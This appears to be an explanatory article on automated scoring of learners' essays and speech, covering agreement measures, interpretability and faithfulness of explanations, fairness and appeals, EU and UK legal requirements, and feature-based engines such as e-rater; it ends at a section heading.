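# Interpretable automated scoring of learners' essays and dialogs

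## What does an automated scorer do, and when is its score interpretable?

An automated scorer is a computer program that assigns a score to a learner's essay, speech or conversation, usually with a statistical model that developers have fitted to scores given by people. School systems and testing companies use automated scorers because training and employing human raters takes a lot of time and money. Some scorers compute features, which are measurable properties of a response such as its errors per hundred words, and combine them by a rule that a person can follow. Others process the text itself using millions of numerical parameters, and no one can trace by eye why a particular essay got a 4 instead of a 5. Specialists in educational measurement disagree about how much that matters and how much accuracy it would be worth giving up to avoid it.

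The response may be an essay, a monolog or a dialog. An essay is the easiest case because the text is complete and has one writer. A monolog is a recording of one person speaking, for instance describing a picture. Pronunciation, pauses and speed count as well as words, and the program normally needs speech recognition, so recognition errors can affect the score. In a dialog, what the learner says depends partly on what the partner has just said. The scorer may also need to measure a different ability, interactional competence, which is the ability to manage a conversation by taking turns, developing topics, repairing misunderstandings and responding fittingly. A transcript of one speaker's words leaves out much of the evidence for this ability.

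How the score is used also matters. A high-stakes test decides something important for the person, such as admission, a visa or graduation. Formative assessment aims to help someone learn rather than certify what they can do. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020), in *Automated Evaluation of Writing*, apply different standards to software in the two settings. When a decision about someone's career depends on the writing, they want valid and fair scores. When the aim is to teach, they would ask whether the first draft of a learner's next essay is better than the first draft of the current one.

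### From responses to a fitted model

Developers start by collecting responses to a task and having people score them against written criteria, called a rubric. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) uses a public collection of 25,996 argumentative essays on 15 topics by students in grades 6 to 12. Raters had scored each essay from 1 to 6. Under the rubric, a 5 or 6 requires a clear point of view, good evidence and sound organisation, while vague opinions and frequent sentence errors put an essay at 3 or below. Only about 4 percent of the essays received a 1 and 3 percent a 6, so a model has few examples of the lowest and highest scores to learn from.

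The next step turns each response into numbers. In a feature-based system, developers decide in advance what to measure, such as length, spelling errors and variety of vocabulary. In a system that works from raw text, a neural network already trained on a very large body of writing converts the words into long strings of numbers whose meaning nobody specified. Ormerod's scorer was of this second type and had six outputs, one for each possible score. Ormerod also tried an intermediate approach, in which other models first tagged claims, evidence and language errors in the essays.

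Developers then fit the model to the human scores. For a feature-based system, they can use ordinary multiple regression, which finds the feature weights that bring the weighted sum closest to those scores. For a neural network, training software adjusts the parameters over many passes to reduce the errors. Either kind of model can fit accidental patterns in its training essays, so developers hold some essays back and compare machine and human scores on those. Ormerod's model was trained on 15,594 essays and tested on 10,402.

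A live testing programme adds more steps. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* documents the scoring of 9,690,388 written answers in the state's reading and language arts tests. Developers fitted the engine on 70 percent of a human-scored sample, used 15 percent to combine pairs of models and kept the last 15 percent for checking. During the testing period they refitted it on that spring's answers. The engine scored every answer. People independently scored about a tenth of the answers, chosen at random, along with answers that had unusual properties and those for which a separate model estimated a low chance of a match with a human score. If an answer had a human score, that score was final. The engine alone supplied the final score for about 72 percent of answers. A few rules operated outside the model, including one that gave a zero, without human review,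 to any essay of eight words or fewer.

### Measuring agreement with human raters

The obvious way to compare two sets of scores is to count how often they match, but the count can flatter a useless program. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) gives the case of a scorer that assigns every essay the commonest score. It may be right 60 percent of the time or more without telling any essay from any other. Researchers therefore usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

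$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D = \sum_{m,h} (m-h)^2\, n_{mh}$$

Here $D$ is the weighted disagreement, $n_{mh}$ is the number of essays with machine score $m$ and human score $h$, and the weight is the squared difference between the two scores. $D_{\text{observed}}$ uses the actual counts. $D_{\text{chance}}$ uses the counts expected if machine and human each gave every score as often as they actually did, but assigned the scores to essays at random. Each expected count is the number of essays with machine score $m$ times the number with human score $h$, divided by the total number of essays (*Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context*, 2025).

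In a hypothetical example, human raters score ten essays from 1 to 3, giving three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. The machine agrees on eight essays but gives a 2 to the other two, which the humans scored 1 and 3. Its totals are therefore two 1s, six 2s and two 3s. The table shows the observed counts, with the counts expected by chance in brackets.

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
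| Human 1 | 2 (0.6) | 1 (1.8) | 0 (0.6) |
| Human 2 | 0 (0.8) | 4 (2.4) | 0 (0.8) |
| Human 3 | 0 (0.6) | 1 (1.8) | 2 (0.6) |

Both observed misses are off by one point, so the weighted observed disagreement is 1 + 1 = 2. By chance, 5.2 essays would be one point apart, with a weight of 1 each, and 1.2 would be two points apart, with a weight of 4 each. The expected disagreement is therefore 5.2 + 4.8 = 10, and QWK is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80.

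If the machine instead gave all ten essays a 2, it would still match the humans on four, but QWK would be 0 because observed and expected disagreement would both be 6. If it matched the humans on nine essays and gave a 3 to one that they scored 1, observed disagreement would be 4 and expected disagreement 12, so QWK would be 0.67. This is lower than in the original example, although the machine made only one mistake.

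*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives .70 as the common rule of thumb for agreement between machine and human scores, on the reasoning that the model then accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores. Two companion rules require that machine-human agreement be no more than .10 below agreement between two humans, and that the average scores differ by less than .15 of a standard deviation. The Texas Education Agency applied versions of all three rules. Ormerod's scorer easily met such standards. Trained on plain text, it reached an average QWK of .860 on the unseen essays, compared with .745 between human raters. Adding tags for the parts of an argument raised the figure to .868, while tags for language errors alone did not help. A machine can exceed the human figure without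 scoring writing more accurately than people do, because inconsistencies in both human raters' scores lower their agreement with each other.

A scorer can have a high QWK and still be inaccurate. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows the convention of calling a QWK of .80 or more "almost perfect". That label would apply to the example above, even though one essay in five got the wrong score. The same paper notes that QWK depends on the distribution of scores and the choice of scale, and that its fixed squared penalty may not match what a one-point gap means in the rubric. Casabianca and colleagues found a test item with a QWK of .86 and almost identical machine and human averages. Yet using the automated scores to predict the raters' "true" score (the average that many raters would give) reduced the squared error by only a quarter compared with giving everyone the mean.

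Agreement with human raters also doesn't show what a model responds to. Validity is the extent to which evidence supports the interpretation and use of a test score, and it depends on whether the score reflects the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. A program could agree well with raters by tracking something that merely accompanies good writing, as the earliest essay scorer was openly designed to do.

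### From punched cards to language models

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Page's 1967 paper *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* reported a trial with 272 essays by high-school students, each scored by at least four teachers. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured thirty properties, including commas, spelling errors and average word length. Page called these measures "proxes" because they approximated the "trins", the intrinsic qualities that a reader cares about, such as apt choice of words. A regression on the proxes gave a multiple correlation of .71 with the human judgments. Variation in word length was the best single predictor. When Page applied weights from one half of the essays to 138 others, the correlations among four teachers and the computer all lay between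 .44 and .61, and the published table did not identify which judge was the computer. The aim was to simulate human ratings "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". Page had hoped to help overworked English teachers, but the most visible use of automated scoring came to be in large standardised tests.

The project revived in the 1990s, when Education Week (1995) reported a trial on 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing examination. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) traces the methods that came next. Latent Semantic Analysis represented the meaning of texts as vectors, and feature-based engines such as e-rater, from the testing organisation ETS, used richer linguistic analysis. Neural scorers that learned directly from essays appeared around 2016, followed by networks pretrained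 on general text, such as BERT, and then by large language models (LLMs), which people can instruct in ordinary language to apply a rubric. Older methods are still used alongside newer ones. LanguageCert's scorer for its academic English test, for example, combines named linguistic features and BERT's representations in one model. Human raters also remain. The ACT, an American admissions test, began using its engine for one of the two rater scores on an essay in October 2022, starting with its international programme (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026, *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report*).

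### Three things "interpretable" can mean

People use "interpretable" to mean three things that serve different needs: a property of the model, an explanation produced after scoring, and general openness about the scoring system.

A model is interpretable in the strict sense if a person can directly follow how it gets from features to a score. Suppose a model computes a score as 2 + 0.005 × (number of words) − 0.2 × (errors per hundred words). An essay of 300 words with five errors per hundred gets 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. Anyone can see that removing two errors per hundred words would raise the score by 0.4, and can object that the formula rewards length. Test developers want to see how a score is computed so they can find faults and check whether the features belong to the construct. A test taker who disputes a result could use the same information to locate the mistake.

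A post-hoc explanation accounts for an opaque model's score after the fact, using a separate method. It may highlight words in the essay or divide the score into contributions from features, as Shapley values do. It often relies on a surrogate model, a simpler model that is fitted to reproduce the opaque model's outputs and can be inspected. Post-hoc explanations appeal to organisations that already have an accurate neural scorer and do not want to replace it, and to auditors who need to examine a scorer someone else built.

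Information about the system as a whole covers how developers built it, how accurate it is and when people step in. A parent can learn from the Texas documentation, for example, that the engine measures grammar, spelling and sentence variety along with features of meaning, and how its accuracy differs between groups of students. The parent can't learn from it why one child's essay got a particular score. For a university or a ministry deciding whether to accept a test, information about the whole system may be more useful than an explanation of a single score, though Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, argue that these users also need evidence that the features and scoring logic capture the rubric. Learners in formative assessment have a more immediate need to know what to change in their work.

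### Fidelity and faithfulness

Fidelity and faithfulness are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. Faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies what determined the score. Both differ from agreement with human raters. In the ten-essay example, a surrogate with perfect fidelity would repeat the machine's two mistakes. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) reports QWK between its neural scorers and the human scores, and a separate statistic for how well each surrogate reproduced the neural scorers.

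High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. If an opaque model rewards length, and the number of commas in the essays rises in proportion to their length, a surrogate that counts commas would reproduce the scores almost exactly but give the wrong reason for them. A learner who added commas in response would gain nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify the assumption needed to infer faithfulness from fidelity, which is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The comma counter violates this assumption. Low fidelity is more conclusive, because an explanation that leads to different scores cannot be a full account of the model.

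Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. A teacher's approval of an explanation is evidence only of its plausibility, because a teacher who could see how the model worked would not need the explanation. An LLM's fluent paragraph about why an essay deserves a 4 can be plausible and still have little to do with the computation that produced the 4. Since any simplified account loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg propose that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input.

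They are equally cautious about models that developers present as readable by design, and treat that description as a claim to check. Anyone can follow the arithmetic in a short regression formula, but a reader still relies on the names of the features. Hemenway and Wolfe disclose that one of their variables, labelled as average word frequency, was computed from average word length.

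## Why should a high-stakes test be able to explain its scores?

A testing organisation could keep its scorer opaque and publish only how closely the scores match those of human raters. Critics object on the grounds of validity, fairness, the ability to challenge a result and the needs of learners. Some of these objections are stronger than others, and some can be met without a model that a person can follow from features to score.

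### Validity

A testing organisation needs evidence that its scores reflect the ability the test is meant to measure. Agreement with human raters can provide only part of this, so the organisation also needs evidence of which features of an essay or dialog affect the automated score. An interpretable model provides that directly.

Professional guidance supports the premises. Three American associations, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014). Burstein and LaFlair (2025), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, treat the *Standards* as a source of best practice for automated scoring in high-stakes tests. Both work for Duolingo, which runs its own English test. One of the *Standards*, specific to scoring algorithms, calls for documenting what responses at each score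 level are like and the theoretical and empirical basis for the algorithm. Agreement figures would cover only part of the empirical basis.

The rules of thumb for agreement (.70, .10 and .15) come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer's *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), which also covers how well the program's measurements fit the construct, how the scores relate to independent measures of ability, whether they generalise across tasks, and the consequences of using them. Hannah and colleagues' (2023) validity argument for automated essay scoring includes an "explanation inference", the step from a consistent score to the claim that the construct accounts for it. A consistent score might equally reflect writing ability or essay length. Page's program of the 1960s was never meant to reproduce how teachers reached their judgments, so it would have provided no evidence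 for this step.

The main difficulty for the validity argument is that developers can look for evidence about the construct without a readable model. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) compares eight model architectures on French essays, evaluating agreement, fairness, prediction errors and the correlation of scores with linguistic features. Developers can also pad an essay with repeated sentences and see whether the score goes up. These checks are worth doing, but a correlation, like the comma-counting surrogate, identifies what accompanies the score, which may not be what produced it. Altering essays gives better evidence, but only about properties that somebody thinks to alter. A short formula shows exactly which features produce the score, although someone must still judge whether a feature such as length belongs to the construct. The validity argument therefore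 makes a strong case for investigating what the scorer responds to, but a weaker one for using a readable model to do it.

### Fairness

A scorer is unfair if it gives different scores to equally able candidates because of something unrelated to the construct. When a model uses named features, people can check whether each one belongs to the construct and works the same way for every group. They can then fix or drop a bad feature, ideally before the test harms anyone.

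The illustrative formula subtracts 0.2 points for each error per hundred words. If its spelling checker recognised only American spellings, a candidate who used six British ones in a 300-word essay would wrongly lose 0.4 points. An auditor could find the fault by reading the list of errors, and could calculate how many points each candidate lost. A neural scorer might learn the same penalty from its training essays, but nobody could find it by reading the parameters.

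Checking features one at a time can miss bias that arises from their combination. Missing articles, short sentences and unusual prepositions may each be fair to count, but together they may reveal a writer's first language. Comparing machine and human scores for each group can expose the resulting gap, and this works equally well for an opaque model. Williamson and colleagues set a stricter limit for this comparison, flagging a difference of .10 of a standard deviation in any group.

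Group comparisons cover only the groups that a testing organisation records, and small groups give unreliable averages. If human raters share the machine's bias, the comparison will show no difference. A comparison can also show a gap but not its cause. Named features help developers find the cause, but developers still need group comparisons to learn whether there is a gap.

### Grounds for an appeal

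A candidate who loses a university place or a visa over a score should be able to challenge it. To make a specific challenge, the candidate has to say what went wrong. A number alone does not show that, so the score should come with reasons. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, similarly argues that people cannot contest an automated decision if they do not know why it went against them. Kim and colleagues add that candidates who can examine an explanation may help the testing organisation find and correct errors.

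An appeal system could do without reasons by having an examiner mark the essay again. That would often be enough for the individual if the examiner judged the essay independently. A randomised experiment that Jim Dickinson describes in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) suggests that seeing the first mark can interfere. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed student work already marked 5/10. The researchers deliberately chose a wrong mark and told some teachers that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI corrected it less than those who thought it came from a colleague, and their marks ended up 22 percent further from the correct one. When the mark was too generous, the label made no difference, so the extra deference to the AI only hurt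 students.

Even an independent second marking corrects only one candidate's score. It does not reveal whether a fault in the scorer affected other candidates, and the candidate has to decide whether to request it without knowing if the score contains an error. Giving reasons for scores would help with both problems, but only if the reasons were faithful to how the scores were produced. A plausible but false reason would lead the candidate to dispute something that played no part in the score.

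### Feedback

Learners improve when they can see how their work differs from better work and what to change. They can't learn either from a score alone, so a scorer meant to help them improve must provide more. Kim and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of the features in a learner's work, and of how the scorer used them, could serve as such feedback.

However, a true explanation of a score can be poor writing advice. The same illustrative formula adds 0.005 points per word, so a learner could gain half a point by writing another hundred words of any quality. Useful feedback depends on features that are worth teaching, and a teacher or a separate program can give it without knowing how the scorer works.

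The need for feedback is a much stronger reason to explain scores in formative assessment than in high-stakes testing, where the main purpose is to certify ability. Still, candidates who fail a high-stakes test may retake it, so they can use guidance too, and advice unrelated to the scoring may not raise their next result.

### Human raters are opaque too

Nobody can directly observe how a human rater gets from an essay to a score. Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review of psychological experiments found that people often cannot report accurately what influenced their judgments. Tests have long relied on human raters despite this, so it may seem inconsistent to demand a better explanation from a machine.

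*Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026) audited the explanations that human graders give. Ten expert tutors produced 400 gradings of 100 narrative essays by secondary-school students. They marked each essay on ten criteria, for a total out of 40, and highlighted passages as evidence for particular criteria. The researchers computed a reconstructed score from the marks and passages, then removed parts of the explanation to see how far that score fell. Removing the criterion for description lowered it by about 34 percent on average, compared with 23 percent for depth of theme, 20 percent for characters, and typically under 1 percent for opening, ending and plot. The paper reports that removing the highlighted passages had minimal effect, and suggests that tutors may choose passages to justify a mark they have already settled on.

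The method produces much of this contrast. For each criterion, the formula gives every highlighted passage the tutor's mark for the whole criterion, then averages those values. If a tutor awards three marks out of four and highlights three passages, each passage counts as 0.75 and the average is 0.75. Deleting passages changes the average only when none remain, whereas deleting the criterion removes its whole term from the reconstruction. The paper reports percentages for removing criteria but not for removing passages, and it presents the results as a diagnosis of how explanations are built, not of what caused the tutors' judgments.

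Two other findings relate more directly to how well outsiders can understand human marks. The number of passages highlighted under each criterion accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in total marks. A simple count shouldn't be expected to predict the mark well, though, because a highlighted passage can illustrate a fault as easily as a strength. The tutor's identity accounted for about 7 percent, separately from differences between essays. A student's mark therefore depended partly on who marked the essay, which the student could not have learned from the explanation.

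The audit gives some grounds for not treating human explanations as a gold standard, though it does not show that the tutors' reasons were false. But the opacity of human raters is a weak excuse for building opaque programs, because testing organisations have ways to limit the harm it does. They have two people mark the same essay, send disagreements to a senior examiner and retrain raters whose standards drift. Different raters' quirks also partly cancel out. A single program applies the same fault to every essay it scores, and in Texas one engine alone decided about 72 percent of more than nine million scores. Developers can also choose to make a program readable, which nobody can do with a rater's mind.

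### Good results may be enough

Another objection is that understanding a scorer would be nice but is unnecessary, because results alone can justify a test's scores. If the scores agree with those of expert raters, stay stable when a candidate repeats the test, are equally accurate for different groups and predict later performance, it is unclear what an explanation would add.

Explaining scores would mainly help in conditions that the developers' results do not cover. Suppose a scorer relies on length, and the longer essays in the developers' sample happen to be better. Its results will look good until candidates start writing long, empty essays. A person who can see that the scorer relies on length can anticipate this problem instead of waiting for it to appear in new data. Kim and colleagues note that scoring models can also become less stable when the population of test takers or the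 scoring criteria change.

The objection is right that results are indispensable. Kim and colleagues, who favour interpretable scoring, warn that an interpretable system does not by itself make scores valid, reliable or fair. Without proper auditing, it may even create a false sense that they are. They want organisations to examine the system's features, its agreement with human judgments, its handling of unusual responses and its consistency across groups of students. An opaque scorer with good evidence on the last three would be a better basis for an admission decision than an untested interpretable one.

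### What test takers, developers and score users need

Kim and colleagues organize their case for explanations by who would use them. People taking a high-stakes test need to trust that their scores are fair and justifiable. Letting them or their representatives trace how a score was decided can support that trust, provided the scoring logic is sound.

Developers need to know which kinds of evidence a scorer detects reliably, because this affects which abilities they can measure and how they should write the tasks. Explanations can also show them which parts of a scorer they could reuse for a new task, and which parts need more data or a different training objective. People who choose tests or act on scores, such as administrators and policymakers, need evidence about the features and scoring logic, and also about how the scores relate to one another. If a test is meant to measure organisation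 and vocabulary separately, for instance, they might ask whether the two scores actually measure different things.

Kim and colleagues drew these needs from the assessment literature without interviewing test takers or anyone else, and they call for field studies to check the list. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison held focus groups with 16 educators to learn what an ethical and meaningful scoring system would have to demonstrate. The educators' concerns included trust, access, digital literacy and fit with classroom practice, and explaining a score would address only some of these.

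Kim and colleagues turn their own list of demands into four design principles and a working scorer. Few systems have met such demands so far. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 competition in which the US National Center for Education Statistics invited programs for scoring mathematics answers. Several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability.

### What European law requires

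European Union law gives some candidates a right to an explanation, but it does not require testing organisations to use interpretable models. The relevant rules are in the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, and in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which in education include systems for deciding admission and systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" (reproduced in slides published by Media & Learning, 2026). A provider may claim an exemption by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before putting the system on the market. A system that profiles people can never be exempt, according to the text of Article 6 in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

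An automated scorer would probably still be classed as high-risk even if a person confirmed its scores. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard draws this conclusion from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026. It is not binding and would not become binding if adopted, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains.

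Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and oversee the system. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that providers could follow to show compliance. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

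The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, in exceptional cases where they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. A scorer already in use before the high-risk rules apply comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

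Article 86 of the Act comes closest to giving candidates a right to reasons. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* quotes the article as entitling that person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, together with the main elements of the decision. An organisation might satisfy this by explaining that a program proposed the score, an examiner confirmed it and the essay's weak structure lowered it. The wording does not entitle the candidate to see the features or their weights.

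The 2026 amendment does not postpone Article 86, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until then. In admissions, the university that rejects an applicant may not operate the scorer, so the applicant may have to ask the testing company about the score and the university about the rejection.

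In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's written examination answers are personal data. It decided the case under the data protection law that the GDPR replaced in 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Where the contract or consent exception applies, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

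The Court's judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22 explained what this information must include. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

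If the ruling were applied to a test, the organisation running it could not just publish a regression formula and leave candidates to work it out. But an interpretable model would make it easy to produce the required explanation. With the illustrative formula, the organisation could tell a candidate that two fewer errors per hundred words would have added 0.4 points. With an opaque scorer, it might have to change the essay and score it again to find out.

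Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without meaningful human input, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on public values in the algorithmic society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. However, Article 86 could be more useful for a score that an examiner genuinely reviews.

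### Academic judgement in the United Kingdom

A different legal question for British universities is whether a mark that AI helped to produce still counts as academic judgement. Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgement. The adjudicator defines this as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that although students cannot dispute the expert's view, they can dispute whether any expert formed one, because who or what decided the mark is a question of fact.

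In a case summary from July 2025, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, which the university denied. The adjudicator thought it reasonable to give the marker's account of the marking more weight than the output of an AI-detection tool. The case doesn't settle what would happen if the marker said that an AI system had proposed the mark.

Having an academic check and sign off each mark may not be enough. Ofqual, the examinations regulator for England, warns in a January 2026 working paper that reviewers may anchor on the machine's mark and may check less well than they would have marked. Marking in parallel, without seeing the machine's score, avoids the anchoring, but Ofqual also notes that properly reviewing every response brings no gain in efficiency. A university may therefore have to choose between saving its academics' time and being able to say that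 they judged the work. An interpretable scorer could show academics what they were endorsing, but it could not supply the expert opinion on which the legal protection depends.

### What one testing organisation publishes

LanguageCert, which offers an English test for university admission, has published more about its automated scorer than how closely it agrees with human raters. Its languages chief, Marios Molfetas, writes in the preface to Lampropoulou and Coniam's *Certifying Quality in Assessment and Learning* (2026) that without transparency, test users cannot meaningfully evaluate a test's validity, reliability and fairness. The company has planned to validate the scorer in three phases. The report by Coniam and colleagues covers the first phase, which compares machine and human scores under normal testing conditions. The second will compare the machine with several independent raters,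 and the third will examine whether it works equally well for different groups of test takers.

LanguageCert combined named features with a neural language model. The features, which developers chose to match the rating scale, include sentence length, readability and diversity of vocabulary. The neural representations capture aspects of meaning and style that such measures miss. A further model turns both into separate scores for task fulfilment, grammar, vocabulary, and organisation and coherence. Coniam and colleagues preferred this design to a generative language model because they expected it to behave more predictably. They acknowledge that the neural representations usually carry more predictive weight than the named features, which are the interpretable part of the system. They do not give the weights of individual features.

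The comparison covered 2,394 test takers, who each completed two writing tasks worth up to 32 points. Machine and human totals correlated at .87 on both tasks. The correlation was between .81 and .84 for task fulfilment, grammar and vocabulary, but only about .75 for organisation and coherence. Coniam and colleagues accept the lower figure as adequate for the first phase and plan to revisit it in the second. Reporting it is useful to universities because organising an argument is central to academic writing.

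The report's figures also show a weakness in the machine's scoring at the extremes. Human scores reached the maximum of 32 on both tasks, while the machine's highest totals were 28 and 27. The machine's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 compared with 6.2 for the human scores. This tendency could disadvantage the strongest writers, but the averages alone would have hidden it because the average difference was under half a point.

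About 1.5 percent of the machine's scores differed from the human scores by enough to trigger a review, compared with about 10 percent when two human raters mark the same script. LanguageCert compared the machine with final human scores, which examiners had already averaged and, where necessary, moderated, so the lower rate does not show that the machine is more reliable than a person. Coniam and colleagues state this limitation and leave the fairer comparison to the second phase.

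In *AI and the Human Touch*, a slide presentation for language educators, LanguageCert says that AI may suggest a score for writing but a person sets the final mark, and that the company uses no AI to score speaking. The validation report helps universities and other institutions judge the system as a whole, but it does not explain any individual candidate's score. It also does not contain results for different groups of test takers, which belong to the third phase. At the end of November 2026, LanguageCert's *Research* page listed the first report but none from the second or third phase.

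## How do feature-based models score essays and recorded speech?

Unlike LanguageCert's scorer, a purely feature-based model relies on named features alone, without a neural component. ETS has used one such model, e-rater, to score essays since 1999. The first version used a statistical procedure to pick the most predictive of more than 60 features. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version, which had only ten features and could use the same ones for every essay topic.

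### What e-rater measured

| Group | Feature | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and style | Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (four features) | Rate of each kind of fault per word |
| Organisation and development | Organisation | Gap between the essay and a standard five-paragraph plan |
| | Development | Average length of the essay's parts, such as its thesis and main points |
| Vocabulary | Vocabulary level | How common the words are |
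| | Word length | Average number of characters |
| Topic vocabulary | Closest score level | The score level whose sample essays have the most similar words |
| | Similarity to the best essays | Overlap in words with top-scoring samples |

To find grammar errors, the program looked for pairs of neighbouring words or parts of speech that were much rarer in edited text than chance would predict. Another program, trained on essays annotated by people, labelled each passage as introduction, thesis, main idea, supporting idea or conclusion. The organisation feature compared these labels with a plan of an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion, so a fourth main point did not raise its value.

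Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features relatively independent of essay length, so they used error rates instead of counts. But many essays had no errors of a given kind, which made the rates awkward to handle statistically. The program therefore added one to every count before dividing by the number of words and taking a logarithm. This treated an error-free essay of 100 words as if it had one error per 100 words, and an error-free essay of 400 words as if it had one per 400. The longer essay got the better grammar value although neither contained a mistake, which a person who knew only the feature's name would not expect.

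### From measurements to a score

The features have different units, so e-rater first standardised them. It subtracted the average value and divided by the standard deviation, so that a value of 1 meant one standard deviation above average. It then took a weighted average and rescaled the result:

$$S = a + b\sum_j w_j z_j, \qquad z_j = \frac{x_j - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the essay's measurement on feature $j$, $\bar{x}_j$ and $s_j$ are that feature's average and standard deviation, and $w_j$ is its weight. Developers chose $a$ and $b$ so that the machine's scores had the same average and spread as a single human rater's. Regression alone produces scores that vary less than human scores. These narrower scores usually agree better with the human ones, but Attali and Burstein preferred the full spread when e-rater was a second rater alongside a person.

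The weights could come from a regression on human scores, expert judgement or both. Attali and Burstein tried several versions on more than 25,000 essays on 64 topics, written by American school students and candidates for a business-school admissions test and the TOEFL, ETS's English test. Organisation and development generally received the largest weights. The two topic-vocabulary features together received only 15 percent on average, so e-rater mostly scored form and structure. ETS built a separate engine, c-rater-ML, to score the content of short answers.

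Nearly 2,000 of the school students had written two essays. Their two e-rater scores correlated at .59, about the same as the .58 for the average of two human raters. After a correction for the inconsistency of both methods, e-rater and human scores correlated at .97, which Attali and Burstein take as evidence that they measure almost the same construct. That reading is a little generous, because they also cite a 1979 comparison that found a corrected correlation of .90 between essays and a multiple-choice test of written English, even though answering grammar questions is a different task from writing an essay.

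ETS still uses named features, and *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025) lists examples under each dimension of the rubric. When candidates write an email, for instance, the engine checks for hedge words and modal verbs as signs of politeness, and counts grammatical and spelling errors under accuracy. For speech, the features include speaking rate, pauses and correct pronunciation. Developers fit the models to human scores, and ETS uses both human scoring and the engines.

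### Reading an invented formula

Suppose a test uses this formula, which is invented for illustration, with all three features standardised:

$$\text{score} = 3.0 + 0.5 \times \text{length} - 0.3 \times \text{error rate} + 0.2 \times \text{lexical variety}$$

An essay that is average on every feature gets 3.0. An essay with a length of 1, an error rate of 2 and a lexical variety of −1 gets 2.7, because its length adds 0.5, its errors subtract 0.6 and its narrow vocabulary subtracts 0.2.

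The learner could be told that errors lowered the score the most, and that an average error rate would have brought it to 3.3. If the average essay had four errors per hundred words, with a standard deviation of two, then this essay had eight, and each reduction of one error per hundred words would raise the score by 0.15 points. The contributions compare the essay with the average one, so a learner with an average error rate would see a contribution of zero but could still gain points by making fewer errors.

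As a description of the arithmetic, all of this is exact. It is less reliable as an account of what makes the essay weak.

### Different weights, nearly the same scores

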